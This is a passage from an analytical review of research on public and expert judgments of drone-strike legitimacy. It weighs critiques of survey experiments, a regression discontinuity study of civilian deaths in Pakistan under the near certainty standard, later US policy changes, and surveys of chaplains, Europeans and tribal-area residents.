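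The results also give mixed evidence on Chapa's suspicion. A civilian death, which is a fact about one strike, changed how much Americans valued multilateral constraint, so they were probably not rating Country X's practices alone. The French preference for tactical, multilateral strikes held whether or not a civilian died, which fits his suspicion better.

Chapa complains that respondents did not know whether the terrorist was a leader or a foot soldier, whether an attack was imminent, or whether Country X could have stopped it in a less harmful way. Philosophers disagree about what makes it permissible to kill someone in war. On the traditional view, soldiers become legitimate targets by belonging to an armed force, while revisionists say it depends on the unjust threat each person poses. Chapa argues that terrorists do not clearly count as soldiers, so the facts about them matter on either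 view. People without any background in philosophy also weigh harms against benefits, and these respondents knew how many civilians the strike would kill but not what it would prevent.

This is a serious objection to relying on the average ratings, since a 6 for killing a bomb-maker means something different from a 6 for killing a driver. It matters less for comparisons between versions, because every group lacked the same information. Those comparisons would be biased only if some versions led people to imagine a more dangerous target. The public also knows little about the targets of many real strikes beyond what the government tells it.

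Chapa also objects that the strategic versions were biased, because the phrase about eroding sovereignty implied that Country X was doing something wrong. Saying instead that it tried to limit the erosion would have pushed respondents the other way. But a negative description should lower ratings, and Americans still rated strategic strikes highest, so any such bias would make the American result more striking. The bias could help explain why the French preferred tactical strikes, and so account for part of the contrast between the two countries, which Chapa praises. The French may object to all strategic strikes, or only to those that openly violate sovereignty.

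He also finds the phrase "as a strategy" confusing, since countries use drones as part of a strategy, and battlefield strikes also serve a strategy. Lushenko and Raman cite Chapa's earlier work to support their distinction between tactical and strategic use. Chapa replies that he had drawn a different distinction, between ethical questions about national policy and those about the people who fight.

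Another objection, raised by Chapa, is that the experiment included no strikes by crewed aircraft. Even the control group read about a drone, so the results might apply equally to any air strike. Chapa is right that the experiment cannot show whether people judge drones differently from other aircraft. But Lushenko and Raman mainly wanted to know why some drone strikes seem more legitimate than others, which did not require a crewed comparison. Adding strikes by crewed aircraft would show whether use and constraint matter more when the attacker faces no risk.

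Chapa's last major criticism is that the book's definition of drone warfare leaves out many real strikes, because it covers only tactical strikes on a recognised battlefield and strategic strikes elsewhere. In October 2016, the United States killed the al-Qaeda leader Faruq al-Qatari in Afghanistan. The strike fits neither category because it was deliberate and did not support ground forces, but took place on a recognised battlefield.

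Chapa used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of strikes in Afghanistan from 2015 to 2020 to show that this was not an isolated case. Of the 90 strikes whose purpose the Bureau could identify, 59 protected friendly forces and 31 were for counterterrorism. He concluded that about a third fall outside the book's categories. The proportion is uncertain because the Bureau could not identify the purpose of most strikes and its database covers crewed aircraft as well as drones.

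Chapa also points out that the definition would include the 2006 killing of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi in Iraq, which F-16 fighters carried out, but he concedes that adding the word "drone" would exclude it. The strikes that the definition leaves out are a bigger problem, because the experiment compared only complete sets of tactical or strategic features. Its results therefore cannot predict how people would judge a strike that mixes the two, such as the one that killed al-Qatari.

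## Strike records and the views of other groups

The American and French surveys measured how people judge strikes they read about. They could not show whether constraint protects civilians, so the researchers turned to the record of American strikes in Pakistan. The surveys also left out people with a closer connection to drones, such as the chaplains who advise American commanders and the Pakistanis who live in the areas struck.

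### Civilian deaths in Pakistan

In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tested whether the near certainty standard reduced civilian deaths. They used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's list of strikes, which draws on news reports and official statements. Where the Bureau gave a range of deaths, they took the midpoint.

They date the standard to July 2011, almost two years before Obama announced it. According to their interviews with people such as Luke Hartig, one of the policy's main authors at the National Security Council, officials had been passing on the new guidance 18 to 30 months before the May 2013 speech. Within that one-year window, they used a statistical search to find when the trend in deaths changed, and estimated July 2011, with a plausible range of May to August. Starting from the announcement would have counted almost two years of stricter strikes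 as part of the old system. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the researchers argue that this mistake is why critics thought the policy had little effect. Chapa thinks the book's interviews settle the date and calls this a major contribution.

In months with at least one strike, drone strikes killed an average of 11.9 civilians a month before July 2011 and 1.7 a month afterwards. Strikes also became less frequent, falling from 5.2 a month to 3.2, but this explains the smaller part of the decline in deaths. Total civilian deaths divided by total strikes fell from 2.3 to 0.5.

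A before-and-after comparison can mislead if deaths were already falling. Raman and colleagues therefore used a method called regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump on top of any gradual trend. In simplified form, the model is:

deaths in a month = starting level + trend + *b* × (1 from July 2011 onwards, 0 before) + chance variation

The analyst fits one trend line to the months before the cutoff and another to the months after it, and *b* is the gap between them at the cutoff. For example, if the earlier line reaches 14 deaths a month in July 2011 and the later line starts at 2, *b* is −12. Months close to the cutoff count most, because fewer other things are likely to have changed between them.

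The researchers estimated a drop of about 12 deaths a month, but the result depends on how many months they included and how they calculated the margin of error. The stricter margins of error in the table allow for uncertainty in the method's correction for curved trends.

| Outcome | Months on each side of July 2011 | Estimated change | Probability of so large a change by chance, ordinary errors | Same, stricter errors |
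|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Civilian deaths per month** | 22 | −12.6 | 3% | 7% |
| | 48 | −8.5 | 3% | 14% |
| **Civilian deaths per strike** | 16 | −2.2 | 5% | 10% |
| | 48 | −1.1 | 7% | 23% |
| **Combatants' share of all deaths** | 17 | +20 percentage points | 4% | 9% |
| | 48 | +12 percentage points | 4% | 15% |

With the stricter standard errors, none of these changes is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but all are in the same direction. The drop grew to about 15 deaths a month when the researchers left out the period between July 2011 and the announcement. That period included two operations in July 2012 that killed civilians.

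Choosing the cutoff date partly from the data on deaths is a weakness, because a search for the sharpest drop tends to find a date where chance has exaggerated it. The probabilities in the table do not account for this search. The interviews limit the problem, but they could not identify the month.

A single strike may also have had a large influence on the estimate. Ansari (2022), in *Precise and Popular*, describes how a drone fired two missiles at a jirga, a meeting of tribal elders, in Datta Khel in 2011 and killed more than 40 people. The strike was in March, four months before the cutoff, and the method gives months that close to the cutoff a lot of weight. By a rough calculation, 40 civilian deaths in that month would account for nearly half of the estimated monthly drop. The months after such a disaster would probably have been less deadly under any policy.

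According to Ansari, a scholar of military technology, the strike led to an internal review that brought several changes. The State Department gained more say over strikes, Pakistani leaders received advance notice of some, and the CIA agreed to pause them while Pakistani officials were visiting the United States. The analysis cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of the near certainty standard.

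Ansari also credits better drones, more analysts and better intelligence. Raman and colleagues reply that even an accurate drone will kill civilians if the rules permit it. Gradual improvements in technology would also not normally produce a sudden break. Raman and colleagues found no sudden change in the number of strikes or in combatant deaths in July 2011, which counts against the idea that the United States had run out of important targets. A comparison with a country where the rules stayed the same would have been stronger evidence, but they lacked suitable data for Afghanistan, the only candidate.

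Civilian deaths clearly fell, and stricter rules probably contributed, but how much is uncertain. The strike records also provide evidence that the surveys could not, because they show what happened under a unilateral constraint, near certainty. The Pakistan study suggests that a country's own limits can protect civilians, even though the French public prefers multilateral ones.

Stricter rules may also have let some terrorists escape. A policy analyst warned the researchers of "missed opportunities", they report in Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how*. They answer that, under the standard, officials must prove they have missed any. Their Modern War Institute article adds that no attacks on the United States from Pakistan followed. This is weak reassurance, because such attacks were rare anyway and militants could also have done harm in Pakistan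 or Afghanistan.

### Deaths averted and the radicalization estimate

Raman and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many lives the standard saved. For each strike after July 2011, they randomly drew a civilian death toll from Obama's earlier strikes, then subtracted the later strike's actual toll. They repeated this 5,000 times and got an average of 320 deaths averted. Lushenko and Raman's book gives a figure of 284.

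Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. At the earlier rate of 2.3 deaths per strike, the 167 later strikes would have killed about 385 civilians. They killed 90, about 295 fewer. But both methods assume that without the new standard, strikes would have stayed as deadly for years, despite better technology and intelligence. If some of the improvement would have happened anyway, the standard saved fewer lives than these totals imply.

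Raman and colleagues also put a monetary value on the 320 lives, using estimates of $200,000 to $800,000 for a life in Pakistan. They report a total of $80 million to $260 million, though 320 times $200,000 is $64 million. They wanted to show how little the United States pays bereaved families. In 2019, its condolence payments in Afghanistan and Iraq ranged from $131 to $35,000.

The book goes much further, claiming that the policy prevented the radicalization and recruitment of up to 6,000 Pakistanis. Lushenko and Raman multiplied their 284 averted deaths by 20, the number of new terrorists that each civilian death supposedly creates, and rounded up the result of 5,680.

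Chapa traced the factor of 20 through the book's citation to an article by Thomas Gregory about how coalition forces in Afghanistan used counts of civilian deaths. The article reproduces a slide from a US Army colonel's presentation that reads "Insurgent math: -1 Civ + 20 INS", meaning that killing one civilian produces 20 insurgents. The slide gives no source for the number, and Gregory himself never claims that one death creates 20 terrorists.

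Chapa also points out that the slide was about insurgents in Afghanistan, while the book applies it to terrorists in Pakistan. People might join both kinds of group for similar reasons, but Lushenko and Raman needed to show this. Chapa notes that even scholars who believe drone strikes create new enemies admit that the effect is very hard to measure.

The same factor implies that the 607 civilians killed in strikes before July 2011 would have produced more than 12,000 terrorists, which shows how much the factor assumes. The estimate of 6,000 therefore has no real evidence behind it. The estimate of deaths averted does not depend on that figure and is much better supported, despite its own uncertainties.

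### What became of the near certainty standard

President Trump's first-term rules kept the standard of near certainty on paper, as Just Security's *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules* explains, but they allowed exceptions. Officials told the *New York Times* that the administration made exceptions often. According to Middle East Eye, "reasonable" certainty, a looser standard, was enough when the civilians at risk were adult men. The researchers' Brookings commentary oversimplifies this when it says that Trump replaced near certainty with reasonable certainty in 2017.

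President Biden tightened the rules again in October 2022. Kokotakis (2023) reported in Lawfare that strikes outside conventional war zones now needed the president's permission as well as near certainty that they would harm no civilians.

Trump rescinded Biden's policy on 30 January 2025 and brought back the first-term rules, which remained in force according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Near certainty is still the official default unless the administration has since changed the text of those rules. But CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a directive letting commanders choose from a wider range of targets with less oversight from Washington. Hegseth confirmed the report.

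The Pentagon also closed its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. The programme had called for commanders to map where civilians were before an attack, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August, in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme and that criticism might lead to its partial restoration.

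The Pentagon has acknowledged that American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) noted that this total excludes the Pentagon's strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The total otherwise covers military operations of every kind, including a bombing campaign in Yemen, so it cannot be used to isolate the effect of looser rules. Repeating the Pakistan analysis would require records of individual strikes in one country before and after January 2025.

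### Army chaplains

US Army chaplains advise commanders on the ethics of using force and counsel the soldiers who fly drones. Lushenko and Carter surveyed 283 chaplains in February 2024 and published the full results in 2025. Except for a control group, each chaplain read about American drone strikes under either near certainty or reasonable certainty, in either a declared or an undeclared theatre of operations. Declared theatres had United Nations approval and American troops on the ground, while undeclared ones had neither. The control group read only that the United States had used drones against terrorists abroad since 2001.

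Chaplains then rated, from 1 to 5, how morally right and how legal the strikes were, and how much they supported them. The separate ratings could show whether chaplains found strikes moral but illegal, which the American and French surveys could not because they had covered only right and wrong.

| Version | Moral rating compared with control group | Legal rating compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
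| **Near certainty, declared theatre** | +7.3% | +7.2% |
| **Reasonable certainty, declared theatre** | −5.9% (not significant) | −1.8% (not significant) |
| **Near certainty, undeclared theatre** | −7.8% (not significant) | About −20% |
| **Reasonable certainty, undeclared theatre** | −18.2% | About −20% |

The near certainty standard did not change chaplains' judgments of the legality of strikes in undeclared theatres, although Obama had introduced it specifically for those places. A promise to spare civilians evidently did not make up for the lack of United Nations approval or American troops. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two absences, because they always occurred together.

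Chaplains gave strikes in declared theatres under near certainty the highest ratings for both morality and legality. They also supported these strikes more than any other kind, but their support was significantly lower than their legitimacy ratings. The correlation between the two attitudes was only about 0.5, whereas moral and legal ratings correlated at 0.77. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly.)

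Lushenko and Carter think the gap arose because chaplains considered the strikes counterproductive. Some chaplains wrote that leaders could easily overuse drones, or that drones had made the military careless. But they were answering a question about their legitimacy ratings, so their comments are only indirect evidence about support. Some chaplains may instead have been reluctant to back a war that put American troops on the ground. Either way, people can consider a strike right and lawful and still have doubts about carrying it out.

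With about 57 chaplains in each group, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences. Some secondary findings are very fragile. For example, women rated strikes as less legal than men did, but only about six people in the sample, or 2 per cent, were women.

Legality had also mattered in the researchers' earlier experiments on drones that use artificial intelligence. In work published in 2022 and 2024, Lushenko and Kreps found that people considered partly autonomous drones more legitimate if they believed the drones complied with international law, and Lushenko found the same for fully autonomous ones. A 2023 study by Kreps, Lushenko and two colleagues found that greater precision raised public support for AI-enabled drones the most. These experiments can show whether concerns about ordinary drones also apply to machines that choose their own targets, which the American and French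 surveys did not cover. The public has become much more familiar with AI since then, so the size of these effects may have changed.

### Italy, Poland and Germany

The United States and France both conduct drone strikes. In 2022, Alparone and colleagues surveyed people in three countries that had not used drones to kill terrorists. They chose Poland because it faced a direct threat from the war in Ukraine, Italy because the dangers it faced were less direct, and Germany because it was reluctant to use force. Respondents had no national record of drone strikes to defend, but they were still judging a plan by their own government.

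Doubts about civilian harm lowered support in all three countries. Telling respondents that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists, a problem of distinction, also lowered support, except in one of the two Italian samples. That sample contained too many young people, so the researchers trust the other more. The concern for civilians that Kreps found among Americans therefore also exists in countries without a drone programme.

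The size of the effect is less clear. Alparone and colleagues report that the warning about casualties lowered ratings by more than one point, but they also give the drop as 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so the second figure amounts to a drop of only about 0.6 points.

The survey also tested whether people favour drones because they keep soldiers safe. Some respondents read an extra sentence saying the strike would put none of their country's military personnel at risk. They rated military deaths as less likely than did other respondents who read about drones (3.5 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but their support was barely higher (4.06 against 4.00). People may already have taken the soldiers' safety for granted, or it may matter less to Europeans than to Americans. The results concern only support, so they cannot show whether Europeans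 would consider the same strikes legitimate.

### Pakistanis in the tribal areas

None of these surveys included people at risk from the strikes. Ansari interviewed 116 residents of Pakistan's tribal belt, where the United States carried out more than 420 strikes. The interviewees included tribal leaders, students, journalists, lawyers and people returning after being displaced. About two-thirds favoured the American programme. Supporters acknowledged that drones had killed civilians, but said that most strikes killed only militants.

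Their reasons had little to do with who approved the strikes. Many hated the Pakistani Taliban, which had terrorised local people. Neither village militias nor the Pakistani army had managed to defeat it. One man from South Waziristan called the drone "a justice-delivering technology" because residents could not fight back. The American and French surveys could not have captured this, since their respondents knew nothing about what the terrorist had done to people living nearby.

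Ansari's findings seem to conflict only partly with a Pew poll that Raman and colleagues cite, in which 94 per cent of Pakistanis thought American strikes killed too many civilians. A person can favour the strikes and still think they kill too many civilians. Most Pakistanis also live far from the tribal areas and know the strikes mainly from the news, whereas Ansari's interviewees could compare drones with life under the Taliban.

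Ansari's 116 interviews cannot show what most residents believed. Ansari sought out people from all seven tribal agencies and from different social backgrounds, but did not select them at random. Some may have hidden their views because they feared the militants or the authorities. Not everyone had seen a strike. One man from North Waziristan had watched drones overhead for weeks at a time but said they never attacked the village, because it had no militants.

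The interviews also complicate the researchers' account of the near certainty standard. Supporters told Ansari that they had opposed the strikes in the early years and came to support them between 2009 and 2011, mostly before the date Raman and colleagues give for the new standard. Ansari attributes the change to better targeting. But the Bureau recorded some very deadly strikes in those years, including Datta Khel, so relief that the Taliban had been weakened may have mattered at least as much as greater safety for civilians.
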